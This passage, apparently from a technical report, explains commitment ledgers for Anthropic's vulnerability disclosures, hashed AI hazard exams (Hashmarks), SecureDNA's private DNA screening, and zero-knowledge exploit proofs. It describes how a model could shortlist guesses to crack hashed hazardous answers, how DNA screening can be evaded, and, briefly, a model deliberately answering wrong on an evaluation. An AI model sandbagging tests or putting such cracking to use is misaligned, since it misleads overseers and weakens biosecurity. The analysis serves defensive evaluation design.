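Because the last item is itself a hash, Anthropic can open a report and still withhold the file that triggers the flaw. It enters "null" for any field that it did not know or did not commit to.

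Anthropic reveals each ledger entry in stages. Before it reports the flaw to the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a commitment date. After it sends the report, it adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings. Once the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the kind of flaw and normally publishes the preimage, which is the text that was hashed. Anyone can then hash that file and compare the result with the ledger. Until the preimage is published, readers cannot check that the displayed severity matches the sealed text.

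Anthropic says it never removes a hash. It marks an entry "withdrawn" if it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details, since an edited text has a new hash and needs a new entry. It marks an entry "duplicate" if the finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Entries marked either way before the reveal show only the hash and the commitment date. If Anthropic revokes a reveal after publication, it also withdraws the preimage, though anyone who has already downloaded the preimage can still check it against the hash.

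### What the ledger proves

An opened entry is good evidence that Anthropic had written the text by the time someone else first saved a copy of the hash. The text includes Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly lower the rating after a maintainer disagrees. If an outside firm revises its own rating later, Anthropic shows the new rating beside the sealed one.

The evidence for a finding's commitment date is weaker than Anthropic first claimed. In May, Anthropic wrote that its hashes allowed a finding's existence and commitment date to be "proved", but it now explains that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Coopersmith's message is independent evidence that a long list existed on 23 May, but he gave only the number of entries, not the hashes, so his message doesn't date any individual entry. A saved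 copy of the page would date the entries it shows. Anthropic also publishes a single hash of the data behind each version of the dashboard. If an outside service timestamped that hash, nobody could later alter the figures for that day without detection.

Dates matter when two groups find the same flaw. Security researchers at Aisle found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If Anthropic had sealed its own finding before the fix, an independently dated hash would show that it hadn't copied the discovery from the fix. Readers would have to take Anthropic's word for a date from its own records.

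The preimage fields that Anthropic lists do not include a nonce, so the hash hides a finding only if the other fields are hard to guess. The identifier helps a little. A typical one is ANT-2026-87DJGDRB, and if Anthropic picks the last eight characters at random, which it doesn't say, there are at most 2.8 trillion possibilities. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in 47 minutes. The free text protects much better, because an attacker would have to reproduce every character of the description, the technical details and the reproduction steps. Someone with access to the same model might get a similar report, but an identical one is very unlikely. Entries with many "null" fields would be easier to guess, and outsiders can't tell how many such entries there are. Adding 32 random bytes to each preimage would remove the doubt about guessing with almost no extra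 work.

Like any commitment, an unopened entry is not evidence that the finding is real. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". When Anthropic published its first totals in May, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding the details and asking the public to trust it. Anthropic answers that complaint only gradually, as it opens the ledger's entries. In the meantime, the evidence that the flaws are real comes from patches, maintainers and the outside firms that check some of the findings.

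Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it reported directly to maintainers without those firms' check, and warns that these may include false alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low severity. Results from one project are weak evidence about the other 679, but they show how far the confirmation rate for unreviewed reports can fall below the firms' 94.2% for the reports they reviewed.

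### VulnCheck's counts

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has examined the ledger several times, with its researcher Patrick Garrity doing the counting. The company gains from publicity about the subject, but many of its figures are simple counts of public entries that others can repeat.

In June 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that the ledger marked only 27 findings as fixed, although Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories. Anthropic had not added any since the launch almost three weeks earlier. Ten sealed findings had passed the ledger's 90-day deadline, and another 168 would pass it within a month. The ledger also omitted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that the April post had publicly described, and it linked only 14 findings to CVE records, entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

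Anthropic has fixed some of this. By November, its list of published records included the FreeBSD flaw and 94 others. One identifier has also changed. Garrity linked a flaw in the publishing program Ghost to finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, and Anthropic now lists the same CVE record under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. The identifier is part of the preimage, so the two findings have different hashes. The rules on edits and duplicates allow for this, but anyone who wants to date the discovery has to know about both findings.

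Garrity repeated the count in September, after Anthropic had added more than a thousand entries. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures are his as reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

| Status in the ledger | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
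| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

The November column matches Anthropic's total of 7,349 entries. Its reported and fixed findings add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 that Anthropic says it reported. The numbers of fixes differ more. In September Anthropic claimed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. In November the figures were 629 and 217. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. But outsiders can't use the ledger to check the other 412 patches it claimed in November.

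Garrity found other totals that didn't agree. In September the separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, but the main ledger had 82. For GitHub's security advisories the figures were 49 and 77. He guessed that Anthropic had compiled the data with AI and reviewed it too little. He also noticed that Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk, so the "public reveal" date on a finding was not the day the public could first see it. Eighteen of the revealed findings had patches older than Anthropic's report, and an independent timestamp would have been most useful for these.

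His argument about false alarms is weaker. In September the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, and he took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the text, and it counts a real bug as valid even if someone else had already reported it. So there can be many withdrawals even if false alarms are rare. The ledger's counts do suggest that there are fewer new, distinct flaws than valid findings.

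Anthropic's corrections support that suspicion. Its November update lowered three of the totals it had published a month earlier, including the number of findings reported to maintainers. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting the many findings that duplicated others, along with some it had withdrawn. Duplicates rose from two entries to more than a fifth of the ledger. Anthropic also changed its dates from Pacific Time to UTC, which moved some by a day, and replaced the date it logged a report in its tracker with one that can be earlier.

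Claude and the maintainers also disagree about severity. Of the findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic instead compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms, and reports that they matched exactly on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Both comparisons can be right, because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't see. Even so, of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms rated only 170 critical and 110 high.

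The sample also makes Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and had confirmed that severity for 62.4%. The equivalent figure in the November comparison is 96%. The November table covers only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic probably sealed few that reviewers had rejected or downgraded.

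### A thousand guesses and ten openings

Better hashing can't stop someone from sealing many predictions and opening only the ones that came true. Suppose she seals 1,000 independent predictions, each with a 1% chance of coming true, and later opens the ten that did. Readers who don't know about the other 990 would think she had remarkable foresight, because the chance of ten such predictions all coming true by luck is one in 10²⁰. But out of 1,000 predictions, about ten should come true by luck, and the chance of getting at least ten is 54%.

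The same trick works for software flaws. A company could seal 1,000 vague suspicions about popular programs, each with a genuine hash and timestamp, then wait for other people to find flaws and open only the suspicions that matched.

The first remedy is to publish all 1,000 hashes on one public list, so that a verifier can see that only ten of the sealed findings have been right. This works only if the prover names the list in advance and gets no credit for hashes outside it. Otherwise she could keep several lists and show people the best one.

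A **Merkle tree** combines many commitments into a single hash. Suppose there are four commitments, c₁ to c₄. The prover hashes them in pairs to get h₁₂ = H(c₁, c₂) and h₃₄ = H(c₃, c₄), then hashes those two values to get the root, H(h₁₂, h₃₄), which she publishes. To open the third commitment, she reveals m₃ and r₃ together with c₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes c₃ = H(m₃, r₃), then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the root with the published value, but learns nothing about the other three messages.

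With 1,024 commitments, each opening needs ten extra hashes, because every level halves the number of branches. One timestamp on the root dates all 1,024, and the prover can't add, remove or change any of them afterwards. A ledger as long as Anthropic's would need 13 extra hashes per opening, or 832 bytes with SHA-3-512.

A Merkle tree by itself, though, makes selective opening easier, because a single hash could stand for four guesses or four million. The prover must therefore state the size of the tree when she publishes the root, and the verifier should reject any opening with the wrong number of levels. A tree with exactly ten levels of branching holds at most 1,024 commitments. The fixed format must limit each commitment to a single finding, or the prover could put a hundred guesses into one file.

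A tree can also hold the separate fields of one report. Anthropic could then open the severity rating months before the technical details, and readers could check at once that it matched the sealed value. Each field would need its own nonce, because a severity rating has only four possible values and readers could otherwise hash each one to find the match.

The strongest remedy is to require people to open every commitment by a fixed date and to count any still sealed after that as a failure. The person with 1,000 predictions would then have a public record of ten right and 990 wrong or unopened.

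Anthropic's ledger partly meets these conditions. It has a public total, and the company promises never to remove a hash. But about 30,000 of the company's 37,966 candidate findings have no entry, so Anthropic decides which ones to seal. Its duty to open entries also has exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made in January 2027, but lets the company adjust them in extenuating circumstances. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company was giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed that deadline. Such extensions make sense because opening an entry too early could harm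 the software's users.

Withdrawn and duplicate entries leave a larger gap. They make up 2,073 entries, or 28% of the ledger, and Anthropic's rules don't require it to open those it marked as withdrawn or duplicate before the reveal. A dishonest prover could use the same rules to withdraw every failed guess. Anthropic could close most of this gap without much risk. Publishing an entry withdrawn as a false alarm should rarely help an attacker, because it describes no real flaw, and Anthropic could open a duplicate on the same day as the entry it duplicates.

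For entries that have to stay sealed, a random check can replace a full opening. The verifier picks 50 of 1,000 entries at random, and the prover opens those privately to an examiner. If 100 of the 1,000 were worthless, the chance of picking none of them would be less than 1%. The prover must publish the whole sealed list before the verifier picks, and must not be able to swap a picked entry for another.

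## Checking answers against a secret hazardous list

The nonce in a commitment stops outsiders from testing guesses against the hash, but some people have a good reason to do so. An AI developer may want to know whether its model can answer dangerous questions about biology. A company that makes DNA to order needs to know whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. In both cases, one party has a secret list and another has an item to check against it. Publishing the list would make the check easy, but it would also let attackers read the list.

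### Hashmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes storing exam answers for AI models the way a well-run website stores passwords. The site keeps only a hash of each password, and when a user logs in, it hashes what she types and compares the two. A hashmark is a test with public questions and hashed answers. Bricman reports no trial of the design.

Several experts write the test, and an auditor assembles it without ever seeing a readable answer:

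1. Each expert writes questions and answers from her own field, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. She answers the ones she is confident about, leaves the rest blank, and hashes and returns her answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered and every question on which their hashes disagree.
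4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

The third step works because identical answers to a question have identical hashes. It tests whether the experts agree, so it doesn't catch a mistake that they all make. It also removes some of the most obscure knowledge, because it discards questions that only one specialist can answer.

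Bricman wants answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous". Suppose a harmless exam asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, and one expert writes "vitamin C" while another writes "ascorbic acid". The auditor sees two unrelated hashes and throws out a good question. If the question stayed in the exam with "vitamin C" as its official answer, a model that wrote "ascorbic acid" would get no credit, and the developer would underestimate what the model knows. So each question has to specify the form of its answer. For a chemical, Bricman suggests asking for the standard name or for the molecule's structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as lines of text. Explanations and practical advice don't fit this format, although someone with a real project would want a lot of both.

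The scurvy question also fails the test of obscurity, because its answer is one of only 13 vitamins and is even easier to guess than a four-digit PIN.

### How much time slow hashing buys

Bricman borrows two defences from password storage. The first is a **salt**, which is extra text hashed with each secret. In a hashmark, the salt is the question, so an attacker has to hash a whole dictionary again for each question instead of hashing it once and using the results against every question on every test. But the salt is public, unlike the nonce in an unopened commitment, so it doesn't protect any single question from guessing.

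The second defence is **slow hashing**, which uses a function designed to need a lot of time and memory. Bricman suggests argon2id, set to 128 rounds and 100 MiB of memory. He estimates that one core of an ordinary processor would take about a minute per hash. The memory requirement makes it harder to speed up the attack with specialised chips that run many calculations at once.

Suppose the answer to a question is the name of a rose, and a catalogue lists 50,000 names. Hashing them all at one minute each takes about 833 core-hours. With 1,000 rented cores, the attacker finishes in 50 minutes. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, she pays about $42.

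A language model can make the list much shorter. If the attacker asks a capable model for the 100 most likely roses and the right one is among them, a single core finds it in under two hours. This can work even if the model would fail the exam. Suppose its first answer is right 5% of the time and its first 100 answers include the right one 60% of the time. Its score of 10 on a 200-question test would look reassuring, but an attacker could use it to recover about 120 of the answers using at most 333 core-hours.

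Slowing the hash further doesn't solve this, because honest developers have to compute it too. A developer who checks one answer to each of the 200 questions needs 200 core-minutes, and an attacker who tries 100 answers to each needs 100 times as much. If the hash takes ten times longer, both times rise tenfold and the ratio stays the same. Security depends on the number of plausible answers an attacker has to try, and better models reduce that number. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. A hashmark also can't be updated once people have downloaded it, so its creators have to consider how well future models will guess.

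Bricman replies that a hashmark only needs to make cracking the answers less attractive than other ways of getting the same knowledge. Bricman also points out that an attacker whose model can produce a good shortlist already has some of that knowledge. But a shortlist can be far less useful than a confirmed answer. If the only other way to identify the right rose were to grow each candidate for a season, the hash could save the attacker years of work.

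An attacker might also use the hashes to train a model to find the answers. Bricman expects this to be inefficient because a hash shows only whether an answer is right or wrong. But developers have since had considerable success training models on mathematics and programming with right-or-wrong feedback. Checking a million practice answers would take about 16,700 core-hours, or roughly $830 at the same assumed price.

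### Reporting only the score

Bricman finds that repeated queries reveal individual answers even if a test reports only how many were right, which might leak less. Suppose an attacker submits answers to 100 questions and scores 40. She then changes her answer to question 7 and resubmits. If the score rises to 41, the new answer is right. If it falls to 39, the old one was right, and if it stays at 40, both are wrong. With 100 candidates for a question, she needs fewer than 100 submissions to find the right one.

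Reporting only a pass or a fail slows this attack, but an attacker one answer short of the pass mark can still use it. Limiting the number of submissions works better. Nobody can enforce a limit if anyone can download the hashes, so the test has to run on a server.

### What a hashmark leaves exposed

The questions are public, which creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Bricman cites an article about files from an al-Qaeda computer. The article suggests that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy they were to make. A list of questions that experts consider dangerous could have a similar effect.

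One of his remedies is to mix in many less dangerous questions, which makes the score less informative. If 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model can score 90% without knowing any of the dangerous answers, or 10% while knowing all of them. Another remedy is to encrypt the later questions with a key made from the earlier answers. But then attackers would concentrate on the first questions, which still have to be readable.

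A hashmark also can't prove a developer's score to anyone else. The developer runs the test, so it can report a worse result than the model achieved or claim a perfect one. The model might also give wrong answers on purpose. Bricman concludes that hashmarks are useful only to developers who sincerely want to know what their own models can do. A regulator would need further evidence, such as the proofs about hidden models that a later section covers.

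### Matching with a secret key

A server can limit guessing if nobody can compute the hashes without its help. The usual tool is an **oblivious pseudorandom function**. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into a value that looks random to anyone without the key. It is oblivious if the server applies the key without learning the client's input or the result.

SecureDNA, a system that screens DNA orders, uses the function fₖ(s) = M(s)ᵏ. Here s is the item, k is the secret key, and M is a public function that hashes the item to an element of a mathematical group. The group has a prime number of elements, q, and it is large enough that nobody can work out k from the results. The exchange has four steps:

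1. The client picks a random number r and sends M(s)ʳ. This hides, or blinds, the item.
2. The server raises that value to the power k and returns M(s)ʳᵏ.
3. The client removes the blinding by raising the reply to the power 1/r, which leaves M(s)ᵏ. Here 1/r means the whole number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by r and divided by q.
4. Someone compares the result with a stored list of M(h)ᵏ for every hazardous item h.

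For example, suppose every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23, with q = 11, M(s) = 3, k = 4 and r = 5. The client computes 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and sends 13 to the server. The server computes 13⁴, which leaves 18, and sends that back. Since 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, the client raises 18 to the power 9 and gets 12. This is the correct result because 3⁴ = 81 also leaves 12. The server receives only 13, which any other item could have produced with a different r.

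If one server held the whole key, a thief who copied the key could test guesses without limit. Designers can instead divide it among several servers. In the example, one server could hold 1 and another 3, which add up to 4. The first would return 13¹ = 13, and the second would return the remainder of 13³, which is 12. The client multiplies 13 by 12 and again gets a remainder of 18, although neither server knows k. SecureDNA uses a related method, Shamir secret sharing, in which a set number of servers can complete the calculation even if others are offline.

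Cryptographers call this form of private matching **private set intersection**. A client can still fill its list with guesses, but now the servers can count them. If they allow 100 queries a day, an attacker needs 500 days to try all 50,000 roses. But an attacker with a good model can still try its 100 best guesses in one day. For an AI exam, the servers could allow each developer one answer per question, if they could stop developers from opening extra accounts.

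### SecureDNA

Many companies that make DNA to order compare the genetic sequence in each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms. The MIT Media Lab's description of SecureDNA lists two problems with older screening methods. First, many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones, so experts have to examine a lot of false alarms. Second, the list of threats is public, so adding a newly discovered threat gives attackers a blueprint and a reason to use it.

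SecureDNA launched in late 2022 and is free. Its designers have tested it on 67 million base pairs (letters) of synthesised DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it can flag a match of only 30 base pairs, while one commercial tool needs at least 50. Checking for shorter matches makes it harder to order a dangerous sequence in small pieces, but shorter sequences are also easier to guess. With four possible letters, there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences of 30. A machine that computed a trillion ordinary hashes a second could try them all in 13 days, so an ordinary hash would not keep the list secret.

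*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the screening works. The DNA company blinds the sequences in an order and sends them to several key servers. It combines the replies, removes the blinding and sends the results to a database of keyed hashes, which reports whether each one is on the list. The database's operator can tell when two orders contain the same listed fragment, but can't read it without the key. A separate curator keeps the readable list. Laboratories with permission to order certain hazardous sequences present a signed exemption and a one-time code.

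A keyed hash has the same weakness as the "vitamin C" answer, because changing one letter of DNA gives an unrelated hash even if the altered DNA works just as well. The curator therefore lists variants that are likely to work, but only some of them, because there are too many to include. An attacker who knew which variants were on the list could use one that was left out, so SecureDNA periodically selects new variants and rehashes the database.

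AI design tools make variants a greater concern. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated screening tools on fragments of AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still thinks developing other approaches is urgent.

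American policy is also moving away from screening by resemblance alone. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, writes that a federal standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026 requires companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a listed threat. When Ram wrote on 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. An exact-match system could meet such a standard only if someone predicted the dangerous variants and added them to the list.

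### Weaknesses outside the cryptography

Sherman and colleagues examined version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA, which has about 64,000 lines of code. They did not review the design of the underlying cryptography, and the attacks they describe work without breaking it. The main problem was how computers identify themselves to each other. A DNA company could verify a server's identity, but the server could not be sure which company it was talking to. A corrupt key server could therefore relay a company's login to an honest server and use that company's query allowance to guess entries on the hazard list.

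The team built a working demonstration. They rated the risk as low because an attacker would first have to compromise a server or trick a company into trusting a fake one. The fix took about five lines of code, and SecureDNA included it in version 1.1.0.

The limits on guessing also looked weak, because each company set its own query limit and could create as many identities as it liked. SecureDNA's developers replied that they rely mainly on monitoring to catch abuse, and the servers now impose limits as well. But the monitoring software is not public, and Sherman and colleagues had not seen it, so outsiders have to trust that it works and that the staff will keep responding to its alerts.

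A third weakness was that the database didn't tie its replies to particular queries. If a company reconnected under the same encrypted session, an attacker could swap one reply for another, so the company might make a hazardous sequence or refuse a harmless one. The current software doesn't allow such reconnections. Version 1.1.0 also has an optional mode in which the database signs a record of the query's hash and its reply, so a company can later prove it screened an order. Sherman and colleagues did not study this mode.

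Sherman and colleagues disagree with SecureDNA's developers about how much the list's secrecy matters. The developers told them that it isn't very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. The main exceptions are recent discoveries and the choice of variants. The developers seemed more concerned about keeping orders secret, since companies might otherwise refuse to use the system. Sherman and colleagues consider the list's secrecy important and point out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret. They find that blinding protects orders well even if the encrypted connection fails, but they are less convinced by the protection of the list.

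Sherman and colleagues note that attackers could also avoid screening altogether by using a company that doesn't screen or by buying a DNA synthesis machine for less than $50,000. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* points out that the new American rules apply only to federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend them to everyone else.

### Keeping the test private

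A simpler option is to keep the answer key private and have its owner mark the answers. Attackers then have no hashes to crack. The owner can replace questions that leak, limit the number of attempts and accept answers in ordinary prose, so "ascorbic acid" gets full marks. But everyone else has to trust the owner to have the right answers and to mark fairly. Publishing a commitment to the key before the test would at least show that the owner didn't change the key after seeing the results.

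In August 2025, NIST, the agency that sets American technical standards, began a monthly test of DNA companies' screening, which it describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. NIST supplies 1,000 sequences to three partners: SecureDNA, the research organisation MITRE and the biosecurity group IBBIS. The companies get the sequences from a partner, label each one "flag" or "no flag", and return the labels for scoring. NIST receives only anonymised results.

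Of the 1,000 sequences, 200 are hazardous, 200 are harmless and 600 don't count towards the score. If the companies don't know which 400 count, they will find it harder to work out the key from their scores. NIST also revises the set for later months, which limits the value of anything they do work out.

To pass, a company must flag more than 95% of the hazardous sequences and have an overall accuracy above 75%. The second condition prevents a company from passing by flagging everything, which would give an accuracy of 50% on the 400 graded sequences. The standard is still lenient, because a company that flagged all 200 hazardous sequences could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and pass. By July 2026 the median company was above both thresholds, at 96.75% and 97.88% respectively.

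Companies know when they are taking this test, but real orders give some evidence of what they do at other times. NIST regularly buys DNA containing fragments of viruses for its work on reference materials. In June 2025 it began placing one such order, which included part of the smallpox virus, with a series of companies. In nine of twelve cases, the company made further checks before supplying the DNA. In the other three, the company processed the order without follow-up because it didn't screen for such sequences, judged the order safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

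If an AI model runs on the developer's computers during a private test, the developer can record the questions and train the next model on them. If the evaluator runs the model instead, the developer has to hand over the weights. An enclave that holds both the test and the model could avoid both problems, and a later section explains how.

Evaluators of hacking ability can often avoid a hazardous answer key. In a capture-the-flag exercise, they hide a random string, called the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and report the flag. A flag of 32 random characters is unambiguous and practically impossible to guess, so evaluators could safely publish even a fast hash of it. Because the flag is random, it doesn't reveal how to break in, but it also doesn't show how the model obtained it. Evaluators have to read the logs to learn whether the model broke in or found the flag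 in a file accidentally left unprotected.

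## Proving in zero knowledge that an exploit works

Evaluators can plant a random flag in an exercise, but software in everyday use contains no such flag. A researcher who has an exploit for such software, meaning an input that uses a flaw to make the program do something forbidden, usually offers a video as evidence. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes the custom among companies that run bug bounties, which are reward schemes for reported flaws. The company asks the researcher to film the screen while she makes the program do something that should be impossible, such as launching the calculator. Videos are easy to fake and don't prove which version of the software was running. The researcher also has to trust the company, which might cut the reward after seeing the exploit.

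A zero-knowledge proof could replace the video. The researcher would prove that she knows an input that passes the public test R, which checks whether the input makes a named program break a stated rule.

### A proof with small numbers

The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a protocol in 1989 for proving knowledge of a secret number. As in the SecureDNA example, every result below is a remainder after division by 23. Exponents are remainders after division by 11, because 3¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1. The prover's secret is w = 7, and she publishes y = 3⁷, which leaves 2. She claims to know the exponent w for which 3ʷ leaves 2.

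1. The prover picks a random number k = 4 and sends a = 3⁴, which leaves 12.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge e from 0 to 10, say 5.
3. The prover sends z = k + e × w = 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6 after division by 11.
4. The verifier checks that 3ᶻ equals a × yᵉ. Here 3⁶ leaves 16, and so does 12 × 2⁵ = 384.

The random k hides w, because any w could have produced the answer 6 with a suitable k. With numbers this small, anyone can find w by trying all 11 exponents, so real systems use groups with about 2²⁵⁶ elements.

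Soundness is not enough here, because it only guarantees that false statements fail. The statement "some power of 3 leaves a remainder of 2" is true whether or not the prover knows the power. Similarly, almost every large program has a flaw, so the verifier wants evidence that the prover has found one.

Cryptographers therefore ask for a **proof of knowledge**, which they define with a procedure called an extractor. The extractor treats the prover as a computer program that it can rewind to the moment after step 1, when k is already fixed. Suppose it sends the challenge 5 and gets 6, then rewinds, sends 8 and gets 5. This gives two equations, k + 5w = 6 and k + 8w = 5. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3w = −1, which is equivalent to 10 because only remainders after division by 11 count, so w = 7. Anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same a can therefore work out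 the secret. A bluffer can prepare for only one challenge and passes with probability 1/11, or about 1 in 2¹²⁸ with challenges of realistic size. A real verifier can't rewind the prover, so she normally can't get the second equation, but a prover who uses the same k in two proofs supplies it and reveals the secret.

The simulator picks the challenge and the answer first, say e = 9 and z = 2, and then calculates the matching a, which is 13. The check passes because 3² and 13 × 2⁹ both leave a remainder of 9. The simulator never used the number 7, yet its transcripts have exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The general definition in *zk-Agreements* (2025) is less strict, and allows simulated and real transcripts to differ as long as no realistic computation can tell them apart. The simulator cannot cheat a live verifier, because a live prover has to send the value a before she hears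 the challenge e.

This argument assumes that the verifier chooses e at random. A dishonest verifier might calculate e from a instead, and the simple simulator doesn't cover that case. Similarly, Berrang and colleagues claim that their proof system is zero knowledge only against a verifier who follows the rules and tries to learn from what she sees.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

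Schnorr's protocol convinces only a verifier who takes part, because the simulator could have produced any recording of the conversation. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove the conversation. The prover computes the challenge herself as e = H(x, a), where H is a hash function and x is the whole statement. She still can't predict e before fixing a. The proof is now a short file that anyone can check at any time, and a dishonest verifier can't influence the challenge.

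The change gives a bluffer more attempts. In a live conversation she has one chance, and failure exposes her. With a hash she can privately try new values of a until the challenge is the one she prepared for. With 11 possible challenges, that takes about 11 attempts. Designers use so many possible challenges that the search is infeasible.

The hash also has to cover everything in the statement. If it leaves out *y*, a cheater can choose *a* and *z* first and then calculate a matching *y*. Small errors like this can break a proof system whose mathematics is sound. Trail of Bits' *Specialized Zero-Knowledge Proof failures* (2022) describes two coding bugs that let attackers trick popular software into accepting proofs of impossible statements.

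### From a program run to equations

An exploit is more complicated than an exponent, but running a program also consists of small calculations. Suppose a toy program has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. It reads a secret number, doubles it, adds 1 and writes to the slot with that number. The input 5 makes it write to slot 11, which doesn't exist.

The prover records the value after each step: r₀ = 5, r₁ = 10, r₂ = 11. Each step has a rule, which she can write as an equation:

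r₁ − 2r₀ = 0  and  r₂ − r₁ − 1 = 0.

A computation rewritten as additions and multiplications in this way is a **proof circuit**. (It has nothing to do with quantum circuits.)

Hiding which instruction the program used at each step takes another equation. If the choice is between doubling r and adding 1 to it, the rule becomes

next value = c × 2r + (1 − c) × (r + 1), with c × (1 − c) = 0.

The second part forces c to be 0 or 1, so the formula covers both instructions and the verifier doesn't learn which was chosen. Comparisons need more equations. To show that 11 is at least 8, the prover writes the difference, 3, as three binary digits and shows that each digit is 0 or 1. For a valid slot, such as 5, the difference would be −3, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 23, and 20 doesn't fit in three binary digits.

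The prover commits to the whole record, and then the verifier picks a random number t (or a hash generates it). Let E₁ and E₂ be the left-hand sides of the two equations for the toy program. The verifier checks both equations at once by testing whether E₁ + t × E₂ = 0. If the record is correct, this holds for every t. If the prover had recorded 5, 9, 12, the sum would be −1 + 2t, which is zero only when t = 12, so the check would fail for the other 22 values. With a million equations, an incorrect record can pass for fewer than a million values of t. Real systems choose t from about 2¹²⁸ values, so the chance of missing an error is less than one in 10³². The commitment's algebraic structure lets the prover show that the combined equation holds without revealing any row of the record.

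Memory needs a separate check, because a value that the program reads may have been written thousands of steps earlier. Green and colleagues explain the usual solution, which is to list every read and write twice, once in the order they happened and once sorted by memory address and then by time. In the sorted list, each read must match the entry just before it at the same address. The prover must also show that both lists contain the same entries, which she can do with another random t. If the entries are 4, 9, 2 in one list and 2, 4, 9 in the other, the product (t − 4)(t − 9)(t − 2) is the same for both. Lists with different entries would almost certainly give different products.

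### Hand-built circuits and virtual machines

A specialist can write the equations for a particular calculation by hand. This usually produces the fastest kind of proof to run, because the proof contains nothing unnecessary, but writing the equations takes a lot of work and every new task needs new ones. Forgetting an equation can let a cheater prove a false result. For example, without the condition c × (1 − c) = 0, a cheater who starts from 5 could set c to 2 and get 14, when the only valid results are 10 (from doubling) and 6 (from adding 1).

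A **zkVM**, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, has equations for a whole processor. Its designers write them once, and a programmer can then prove a run of any program compiled for that processor. Google used a zkVM in 2026 for its proof about hidden quantum circuits. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2026) lists six zkVMs that use RISC-V, a standard instruction set for ordinary chips, so programmers can write in familiar languages such as Rust and C. Proving is slower with RISC-V because its instructions weren't designed for proofs and need more equations than instructions that were. Some zkVMs speed up proving by adding hand-built circuits for common tasks such as hashing.

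A zkVM's user also has to trust more software. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh divide the process into three stages: a compiler translates the program, a runtime executes it and writes the record, and the equations check the record. Only the last stage offers a mathematical guarantee. A compiler bug could produce a valid proof about the wrong program. They count the runtime as trusted too, though an error there should lead to a rejected proof if the equations describe every instruction completely.

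The equations that a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) uses to check a program's execution don't always rule out an incorrect one. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown soundness flaws in zkVMs that already protect billions of dollars. The maintainers confirmed and patched all of them. A dishonest researcher could use a flaw like these to make a false proof that passes the check for an exploit that doesn't exist, so a vendor should check proofs only with up-to-date software.

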